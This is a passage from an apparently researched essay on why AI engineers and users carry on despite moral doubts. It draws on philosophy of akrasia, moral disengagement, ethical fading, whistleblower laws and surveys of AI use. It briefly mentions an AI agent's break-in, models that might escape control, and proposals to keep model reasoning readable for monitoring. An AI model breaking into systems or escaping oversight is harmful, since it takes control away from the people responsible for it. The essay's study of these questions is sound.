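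Michael Stocker argued that mood, energy and interest all affect whether a person pursues what they consider good. Someone exhausted or in despair can see the value of an action as clearly as before but have no motivation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case, a woman who has helped the sick and poor for 20 years. She decides she has done enough and stops feeling motivated, although she isn't depressed and still believes she ought to continue.

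These theories lead to different expectations about an engineer who condemns her own work but carries on. A moderate internalist expects her to feel some pull towards leaving, which might show in guilt, a job search or a request to move to a safety team. Brink would allow that she might feel no pull, though he would expect this to be rare. Stocker would ask whether she had once felt a pull and lost it. None of the three would conclude that she was lying about her views just because she stayed. Only Hare's view, the least plausible of these theories, comes close to that.

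### How closely behaviour follows moral views

In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies that compared people's moral reasoning with their behaviour. Researchers typically gave people a moral dilemma and scored the reasons for their answers, with higher scores for appeals to principle than for appeals to punishment or approval. In roughly three-quarters of the studies, people with higher scores behaved better.

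Blasi counted studies rather than averaging the size of their results, so his total can't be used to tell how strong the connection was. He also found little support for the idea that people with the most advanced reasoning are better at resisting social pressure when they act. These studies mostly measured how well people reason about morality in general, whereas the engineer has already reached a conclusion about her own job.

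*Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies of moral identity, with more than 30,000 participants in total. People have a strong moral identity if being honest, fair or kind is central to how they see themselves, which is closer to commitment than judging something wrong is. Most of the studies listed nine traits of a moral person and asked participants how strongly they wanted to have those traits. Hertz and Krettenauer compared the answers with behaviour such as volunteering, cheating or aggression.

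The average correlation between moral identity and moral behaviour was 0.22, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that each measure perfectly predicts the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so moral identity accounts for about 5% of the differences in people's moral behaviour.

If moral identity had nothing to do with behaviour, about 50 out of 100 people with a stronger than average moral identity would also behave better than average. The last column of the table shows the expected number for different correlations, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve.

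| How the studies measured identity and behaviour | Correlation | Share of variation | Better than average, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants reported both | 0.25 | 6% | 58 |
| Participants reported identity, others reported or observed behaviour | 0.21 | 4% | 57 |
| Indirect tests of identity, or reminders of it | 0.11 | 1% | 54 |

People may exaggerate both their values and their good deeds. This probably explains part of the difference between the first two rows, but the difference is small. The low figure in the last row comes from only ten results. Six of those were from experiments that reminded people of their moral identity, and the reminder may have been too weak to change what they did.

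A correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and behaviour is about average for social psychology, and Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts behaviour no better than moral judgement or moral emotions do. The results also varied widely between studies. In a company with thousands of employees, a link of this size could noticeably change how many speak up or resign, but it would be almost useless for predicting whether a particular engineer will.

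Correlations also don't establish whether people's values cause their behaviour, which experiments can test better. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experimental tests that had changed people's intentions, and checked whether their behaviour changed too.

On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores again follow bell curves, the average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%. Changing people's intentions therefore does affect what they do, but behaviour changes little more than half as much as intentions. The effect on behaviour was smaller where people had little control over it or where habits could form.

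Many of these experiments concerned health, where people can try again the next day. Resigning is a single act that is hard to undo, so the figures may not apply to it. The experiments also start with intentions, but the engineer's problem starts a step earlier, since a person can think for years that she ought to resign without ever intending to.

For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred professors in five American states and checked some of the answers against other evidence, such as voting records. The contrast between moral judgment and behaviour was clearest for eating meat.

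| | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Said they ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other subjects | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat. But they were only slightly less likely to have eaten it recently, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the other questions, ethicists also behaved no better overall than their colleagues.

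The first row does not prove that ethicists do what they condemn. Since 60% condemned eating meat and 37% had just eaten it, the two groups could in principle have been entirely different people. The comparison between departments is more informative. If moral judgement strongly controlled what people ate, the 41-percentage-point difference in opinion should have produced a much larger difference than 8 points in who ate meat at dinner.

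Eating meat, like working on AI, is legal and common among one's colleagues, and one person's refusal has little visible effect. But a professor who gives up beef loses far less than an engineer who gives up unvested shares, so the connection between judgement and action could well be weaker at a frontier developer. On the other hand, people think harder about where to work than about what to eat, which might make the connection stronger.

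### A choice renewed for years

Philosophers usually illustrate weakness of will with brief temptations, such as a drink or a dessert. An engineer at a frontier developer has years to reconsider her work, so she is less likely to be acting on impulse and more likely to have either come to think the work acceptable or stopped asking herself whether it is.

Weakness of will can still last for years if the same temptation keeps returning. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means a reward's appeal rises steeply just before they can have it. In a common formula, a reward's present appeal is its full value divided by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience.

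Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1 per year. Each December the engineer can stay for the next model, which is worth 60 to her immediately, or resign for work she considers better, which is worth 100 to her a year later.

- Three years ahead, staying has an appeal of 60/4 = 15 and resigning 100/5 = 20, so she plans to resign.
- On the day, staying has an appeal of 60/1 = 60 and resigning 100/2 = 50, so she stays.

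She can repeat this every December, always sincerely planning to leave next time. Someone who discounted each year of delay by the same percentage would never reverse their preference like this.

The example also suggests a test. In January the engineer should welcome a way to commit herself to leaving, such as giving notice eleven months early or promising a large donation if she is still there at the end of the year. A colleague who thinks staying is right would have no reason to make such a commitment. If many employees who condemned their own work made one, weakness of will would be a good explanation of why they had stayed.

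Some people may need determination to act against their judgement. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* explores whether someone can be strong-willed in doing so. An engineer might resolve to stay until her shares vest, and do so through three miserable years, while believing throughout that she ought to leave. She would be acting against her judgement in Davidson's sense, but she would hardly be weak-willed in Holton's sense, since she would not have given up a resolution too readily.

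The listlessness Stocker describes fits AI developers less well, because training a frontier model takes long hours and intense concentration, which a person in general despair would probably struggle to sustain. The aid worker's more selective loss of motivation is easier to imagine, since someone could stay fascinated by the research after years of worrying had worn out their concern. Showing this would require evidence that the concern once affected what they did, for example that they used to raise objections and have stopped, although they still think the objections are right.

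Amoralism, as Brink describes it, is even less likely to explain the behaviour of most of the worried employees who have spoken publicly. People who didn't care would have had little reason to sign the July 2026 letter about slowing AI development. But signing it doesn't show that they acted against their own judgement either, since they may have wanted every company to slow down and still thought it right to stay at theirs.

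Nearly all the public evidence has the same problem. Hubinger and Marks warned that AI could kill everyone, but they would be weak-willed in Davidson's sense only if they also thought that they personally ought to stop working at Anthropic. Their warnings don't imply that. Rotblat's careerists come closer, though even they might have denied that each of them had a duty to leave.

Holton's account is the most promising for people who joined a developer with reservations, because it allows their judgement to change along the way. It also fits the experiments on self-serving bias. An employee may tell friends what would make her quit, see it happen, and then find a reason why it doesn't count. She may never feel a conflict between what she thinks and what she does. Moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off self-condemnation, could have the same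 result even in someone who had never made a resolution.

Researchers could look for this by asking new employees at AI companies, in confidence, whether they think it is right to work there and what would make them leave, and repeating the questions every year. Employees who stayed while still saying each year that they ought to leave would be acting against their own judgement. If an employee's conditions for leaving had been met and she had replaced them with new ones, the researchers could check whether her reasons for staying rested on anything she hadn't known when she set the original conditions. If she had already considered and rejected those reasons back then, she probably gave up her resolution too easily.

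## The view that organisations separate people's judgements from their work

An engineer at a frontier developer has managers and colleagues who influence what she learns about the risks, how she describes them and whether she regards the decision to build a model as hers. Psychologists, political theorists and sociologists have described several ways in which people in organisations take part in things they would condemn if they faced them alone. If they are right, an engineer who carries on isn't necessarily greedy or weak-willed, because she may never have judged her own part in the work.

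### How people switch off self-condemnation

Albert Bandura thought that people usually avoid doing what they consider wrong because they would condemn themselves for it. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he described eight ways people switch off this self-condemnation. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form of moral disengagement | What the person does | Example from AI work |
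|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a worthy end | "Every month of delay costs lives that AI could save." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives something harmful a mild name | Calling an AI agent's break-in "unexpected behaviour" |
| Advantageous comparison | Points to something worse | "Our rivals test their models far less than we do." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the decision as an authority's | "If this were dangerous, the government would forbid it." |
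| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the responsibility over many people | "I only maintain the training software." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the harm | Reading a model's test scores but not its incident reports |
| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing the people affected as people | Calling those whom a system misjudges "edge cases" |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the people who suffer the harm | "Anyone who took medical advice from a chatbot should have known better." |

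OpenAI's term "iterative deployment" may be a real example of euphemistic labelling. It refers to releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's model launches, criticised this approach after resigning in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The term is a euphemism only if the policy is reckless. Releasing a fairly harmless model can reveal problems that testers would miss, but release is a poor way to learn about a model that might escape control.

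Several of the reasons in the table may also be true. AI may save lives, and one company may test more than its rivals. Bandura's list identifies the kinds of reasons people use to excuse themselves, but it can't show that a particular reason is false. It helps to ask whether people apply their reasons consistently. For example, an engineer who justifies her work by pointing to careless rivals should become less comfortable with that work if those rivals become more careful.

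Celia Moore and colleagues found in *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (2012) that people who agreed more readily with such excuses also behaved less ethically at work, according to themselves, their colleagues and their supervisors. This supports Bandura's general idea, but the study was not about AI, and a correlation can't show that the excuses caused the behaviour. *AI virtues* (2020) applies the idea to AI research and recommends prudence, partly as a habit of noticing when one makes such excuses.

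### When nobody makes the whole decision

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. When many people contribute to a policy, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Frontier AI models raise the same problem. One team gathers data, others train and test the model, another writes the safety report, and executives decide when to release the model. A tester can report a danger accurately and consider the job done, while the executives assume the testers would have objected more strongly if the danger were serious.

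Knowledge, like responsibility, can be scattered across an organisation. Before the Hugging Face attack, different people at OpenAI noticed different warning signs. Each may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but together they knew enough to justify a much closer look.

Thompson held that people in such cases are still responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. On this view, responsibility doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of people involved. If a thousand employees knowingly help to release a dangerous model, each bears more than a thousandth of the blame. The problem of many hands may therefore explain why employees feel little responsibility without excusing them.

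Managers also learn which concerns their superiors want to hear. The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at American companies for *Moral Mazes* (1988) and found that, at work, they came to treat what their superiors wanted as what was right. Superiors tended to give general instructions and leave the details to subordinates, who took the blame if something went wrong. When Jackall discussed an executive who had lost his job after reporting financial irregularities, other managers tended to think he had been foolish to break the unwritten rules.

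An AI company can publish careful safety principles while its staff learn different priorities from its deadlines. The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* mentions claims that OpenAI finished the safety tests of GPT-4o in a week to meet a release date in May 2024. If so, a tester could easily have concluded that the date mattered more than the tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on the risks of very powerful AI, left that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024).

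If managers follow their superiors' wishes, as Jackall found, this can lead them to slow work down as well as speed it up. We would expect them to have proposed more delays after Altman and Amodei endorsed pacing in September 2026. A rise in such proposals, without any new evidence of danger, would suggest that managers had previously kept them to themselves.

### When a decision stops looking like a moral one

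Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick used the term "ethical fading" in 2004 for a process in which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision. A manager might ask whether a model is ready to sell and whether the lawyers have approved it, but never whether releasing it is right. The manager then feels no conflict, unlike someone who uses one of Bandura's excuses, who has usually noticed something to excuse.

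Tenbrunsel and Messick showed in a 1999 experiment how easily this can happen. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose companies had agreed to cut their emissions. Some faced a low chance of inspection and a small fine if they were caught breaking the agreement, while others faced no penalty. Those who faced the weak penalty broke the agreement more often. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision, in which they could weigh the fine against the cost of complying, and less likely to see it as an ethical one.

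This is a reason to doubt whether small fines would make AI developers more careful. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, defined as those with annual revenues above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists failing to report a serious incident among the violations. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Managers might come to treat the fine as a price, although they would also have to consider the bad publicity. A real company also might not behave like people in an experiment.

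Studies of how people think about AI suggest that moral concerns can fade from view. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers typically approached responsibility as a matter of money, customers or the law. They thought of harm mainly as physical and ignored the possible social and emotional effects of their systems. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), many participants favoured unfettered AI development and regarded morality as a solved problem or as outside the scope of technological work. Participants who did discuss moral questions usually stressed only the benefits or only the risks.

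These answers fit ethical fading, but some participants may have thought about the question and concluded that voters or lawmakers should settle it. Others may have already wanted faster development and then found moral questions irrelevant. To show fading, researchers would need to ask the same people before they joined an AI company and again after a few years there.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a moral conflict by not finding out what their choices do to others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Each participant chose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. The participant always got $6 for option A and $5 for option B, but the stranger's share depended on the version of the game.

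| | Participant gets | Stranger gets in version 1 | Stranger gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **Option B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

One group knew that they were playing version 1. Of these 19 people, 14 (74%) chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger got four more. Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one they were playing, at no cost, but 44% didn't. Of the 16 in this group who were in fact playing version 1, only 6 (38%) chose B.

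Someone who doesn't click can tell themselves that A does no harm on average, since the stranger can expect $3 from either option. But a person who wanted to be fair could have clicked before choosing. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who share fairly do so because they don't want to appear selfish, to themselves or to others, and that ignorance gives them an excuse.

The groups were small, but later experiments support the main finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 22 studies, which had 6,531 participants in total. When people could avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else, 40% did so. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when researchers told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

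Not everyone who stays ignorant is looking for an excuse. Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically. Generous people seem more likely to look, and some of those who stay ignorant may just be inattentive. Zachary Grossman (2014) found that far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively than when they only had to do nothing. A company that wanted its engineers to know about accidents could send every incident report to the people who built the model, without waiting for them to ask.

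A thorough safety test takes staff, time and computing power, so an AI developer that skips one may only be saving money. Refusing a free test by a trusted outsider would be better evidence that the developer is deliberately avoiding knowledge of the risks, although it might refuse in order to protect its secrets.

The law can also give companies a reason to monitor their models less. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, so a company that monitors less has less to report. The statute partly offsets this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

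### What people who work on AI report

Interview studies from the early 2020s suggest that many AI workers see moral problems but lack the authority to solve them. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Their companies often acted only after bad publicity, and judged staff by product and revenue targets that took little account of preventing harm.

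In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention when colleagues were preparing for the next launch, and found it hard to show the value of their work in the metrics their companies rewarded. When a company reorganised its teams, these workers lost contacts they depended on. Those who raised concerns took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

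David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 for *It's About Power* (2023). The participants' worries included military applications, surveillance and advertising, and ranged from faults in one product to whether a whole business should exist. Some objected, refused the work or resigned. Others needed the income or a visa tied to their job, or worked in places where criticism was unwelcome.

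Newer studies describe similar obstacles. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) studied software practitioners in general and found companies that encouraged excessive data collection or neglected accessibility to save money. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) points to practitioners' lack of formal training in ethics. Timing can also matter. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) gives the example of developers who discover an ethical problem in a hiring tool after much of the work is done, and argues that the industry has not given developers the power to refuse unethical work.

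Most of the concerns in these studies were about bias, privacy or the misuse of a product, not human extinction. A leading AI researcher can also find another job far more easily than an engineer whose visa depends on an employer. And people who have stopped noticing moral questions are probably less likely to volunteer for an interview about ethics, so the studies may make AI workers seem more troubled than they are. Even anonymous participants risk being recognised because the field is so small, so *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), another interview study, gives their employers and job titles only in general terms.

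### Why worried employees keep quiet

Employees in ordinary workplaces often keep concerns to themselves. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common fear was being seen as negative or as troublemakers. Some also thought speaking up would make no difference.

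People at frontier developers may have a more principled reason to keep quiet. Gladstone AI, which wrote a report for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that many of those who privately shared concerns thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. This resembles the careful-company argument, applied to one person. It can justify waiting, but an employee who always saves her influence for a more important decision may never use it.

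OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 gave worried staff another reason for caution. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking secrets about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. According to the article, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to him.

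All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI says, in a statement quoted at length in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from the company's investigation. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because those employees can't see the evidence either. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

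### Channels for objecting

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter that became known as "A Right to Warn". Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, lists its four requests to AI companies:

- Stop using agreements that forbid former employees to criticise the company.
- Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators.
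- Support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against employees who go public after the official channels have failed.

Several of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get permission before reporting problems to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy respected employees' rights and that it had already changed its procedures.

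Some of the letter's requests have since become law in California. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting process and forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks. An employee can sue, and once she has shown a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

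In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) points out that this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and outside auditors have no protection under the statute, and an engineer on another team who notices a danger by chance may have none either. This is a serious gap if knowledge in AI companies is as scattered as the problem of many hands suggests. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Luskin also criticises its lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Without them, an employee who lost $20 million in unvested shares might win her case but not recover their value.

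Other states have followed. An Illinois statute that takes effect in January 2027 includes protections for whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Connecticut has adopted rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to file confidential complaints through a secure website.

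A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law would also protect whistleblowers.

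### Whether objections change decisions

There is little public evidence of how often AI workers use these legal channels. In most known cases where workers had influence, they talked to their colleagues and superiors or appealed to the public.

The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had achieved a good deal. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang coined the term "pacing", which Amodei and Altman later adopted, and that Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed in writing that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and OpenAI has since said it agrees that the whole industry should commit to keeping models open to monitoring.

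But it is hard to know how much the researchers' efforts mattered, because the attack had already put OpenAI under pressure to allow an investigation, and Coxon's resignation had drawn attention to pacing. A company can also agree with a proposal in principle without acting on it. Kokotajlo, who helped organise the 2024 letter, had earlier urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by putting more resources into safeguards and fewer into new products. He said that Altman claimed to agree, but that very little changed.

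Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight for a different approach, but came to doubt that this was realistic because the company moved so fast. His account suggests that speed can weaken internal objections, because by the time an employee has persuaded her colleagues that one launch was a mistake, they are working on the next.

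### Do these mechanisms explain anything particular to AI?

Hospitals, banks and car makers also have deadlines, hierarchies and a division of labour, and their employees keep quiet too. These mechanisms could still help explain why people build something they think might kill everyone, because a common cause can have unusually serious effects. Competition, for example, is found in most industries and is still relevant to AI.

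A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. Moral disengagement and ethical fading should make employees play down the danger or stop noticing it, yet some people at frontier developers talk about it very openly. While he worked at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Such employees may still be unusual. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Wang's guess that the 1,386 people who signed the July letter about slowing AI development made up about 8 to 10% of the staff at frontier developers. The others may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid to sign or given the matter little thought.

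Safety teams offer a way to test how much organisations matter. Their job is to look for dangers and report them, so the division of labour gives them less of an excuse to ignore what they find. If developers carry on mainly because of ignorance and scattered responsibility, giving a safety team clear evidence and direct access to executives should often change the company's plans. If executives understand the warnings and go ahead anyway, competition, money or an honest disagreement about the risk is a better explanation. Kokotajlo's conversation with Altman is some evidence for this, though it is a single conversation reported by one person.

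A safety team can also make it easier for everyone else to stop worrying. An engineer may assume the team would stop a dangerous release, even though it may only have the power to advise. To test whether people's jobs affect their judgement, researchers could follow engineers whom a company moves between product and safety teams for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If the engineers' estimates of the danger, or their willingness to object, rose when they joined a safety team and fell when they left, the job itself would be affecting their judgement. Comparing safety researchers with other engineers would not reveal this effect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose safety work.

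## Why people who worry about AI go on using it

Many people who worry about AI keep using it, although most people could give up chatbots at little financial cost. An engineer who leaves a frontier developer, by contrast, may lose shares worth millions.

### How far worry and use overlap

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% to 55% over the same period. The question doesn't mention any particular danger, so someone worried about losing a job and someone worried about extinction can give the same answer.

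*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 5,119 American adults that February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. It also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Because 63 and 49 add up to 112, at least 12% of adults must both use chatbots and think AI is advancing too quickly. The real figure could be anywhere from 12% to 49%. The 40% who expected AI to harm society could in theory include no chatbot users.

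Two surveys of young Americans compared the worries of AI users and non-users. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) asked 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 whether they agreed with statements about AI, including that it makes them anxious (sample size from Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*, 2026). For *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,214 people aged 12 to 29. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* gives the results for students who did and didn't use AI.

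| | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes them anxious (Gallup, daily users) | 28% | 60% |
| AI makes them angry (Gallup, daily users) | 18% | 59% |
| AI harms critical thinking (RAND, students) | 60% | 78% |

Users worry less than non-users, but many of them still worry. In Gallup's survey, 42% of respondents were anxious. The 19% who never used AI account for about 11 of those 42 percentage points, since 60% of them were anxious. Users account for the other 31 points, so nearly three-quarters of the anxious respondents used AI at least occasionally, though some did so only once every few months.

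Worry may keep some people away from AI, and using it may reassure others. Researchers can't separate these effects with a single survey. But feelings can change without much effect on use. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Gallup's respondents who said AI made them angry rose by nine points, to 31%, and the share who said it excited them fell by 14 points. About half used AI at least weekly in both years.

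### An immediate benefit and a distant cost

Gottfried and colleagues found that about 61% of American adults who use chatbots say the tools help their productivity, while about 10% say they hurt it. The benefit often comes within a minute, such as when a student gets an explanation of a difficult article at midnight or an office worker gets a first draft before a meeting. The possible harm comes later and may affect someone else.

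As an invented example, suppose each person in a country of 300 million gains $10 from using AI, but their use does $30 of harm, spread evenly over everyone. Each user bears only a ten-millionth of a dollar of the harm they cause, so using AI is in their interest. If everyone uses it, each person gains $10 and suffers $30 of harm. Anyone who then stops loses the $10 and still suffers almost all of the $30.

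This is a collective action problem like the one between developers, but with far more participants. Two companies can at least watch each other and respond, but someone who stops using a chatbot can't expect 300 million strangers to notice. Concern about such a small contribution therefore rarely changes what people do, whether or not the contribution matters morally.

Students who use a tool that they think harms their own minds bear most of that harm themselves, so the example doesn't explain their choice. Delay probably matters more. An essay may be due tomorrow, while any loss of skill may not show until an exam or a first job. When Gallup asked about AI tools designed mainly to complete tasks faster, 80% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that such tools would make learning harder in the future. In the same survey, 56% agreed that AI helps them finish work faster.

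Students may also be wrong about the harm. Heather Schwartz of RAND told Education Week (2026) that students' belief that AI harms their critical thinking doesn't prove that it does, although she added that a handful of studies suggest they use it as a crutch. Their belief matters for explaining their behaviour even if it is wrong.

### Keeping up with classmates

Someone who gives up AI may also fall behind the people who don't. In December 2025, 94% of the 1,054 British undergraduates surveyed for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. If teachers come to expect the quality of work that students produce with AI, a student who works without it may get a lower mark than the same essay would once have earned.

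However, few students give this as their reason. When Stephenson and Armstrong asked students what made them more likely to use AI for their studies, allowing any number of answers, 47% chose improving the quality of their work and 45% chose saving time. Only 14% chose other students' use of AI, and the same share chose encouragement from their university.

The 14% may understate peer pressure. A student who wants better work may want it to be better than other people's, and people don't always recognise or admit that they are following a crowd. But the survey doesn't suggest that most students would happily stop if their classmates did. Nearly half said AI had improved their experience as students, and according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026), only 16% said it had made it worse.

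Most of the students (68%) thought AI skills were essential to thrive in today's world. McClain and Park found that 71% of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Worry can therefore be a reason to use AI, since someone who expects job losses may learn the tools to avoid being among the first to lose their job.

### When the employer wants it

Some employers leave their staff little choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the online shopping company Shopify made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

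Their own study follows a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The target was to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before merging it. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit developers' use of them.

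He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Output barely changed when the mandate began. It rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

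The mandate led to widespread adoption, but not by everyone. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never used either of the two coding tools whose use the company logged. Some of them may have left before the tools were widely available, so they weren't necessarily refusing. The logs also can't show how many of the other 451 had misgivings about AI, so the study can't show how often workers set aside objections to comply. It is good evidence, though, that a company can make AI a normal part of the job within a year.

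It also shows how AI can change the work of someone who avoids it. The average reviewer's load doubled because the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews became far more common. A developer who wrote every line by hand would still have had to handle a large amount of code that colleagues had produced with AI.

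Many people who doubt AI may feel pressure to use it at work. Among Gallup's employed respondents, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits, and only 15% thought the opposite. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* describes a survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, in which 58% said they intentionally used AI at work. These figures don't show how many users would stop if their managers didn't mind.

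### A product its own users would rather not have

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to people by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can be badly misleading if the product also hurts people who don't use it. A student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may miss invitations and jokes, so she might demand a lot of money to leave even if she wishes Instagram had never existed.

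The table shows how this works for one student, again with invented figures.

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$15 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$60 |

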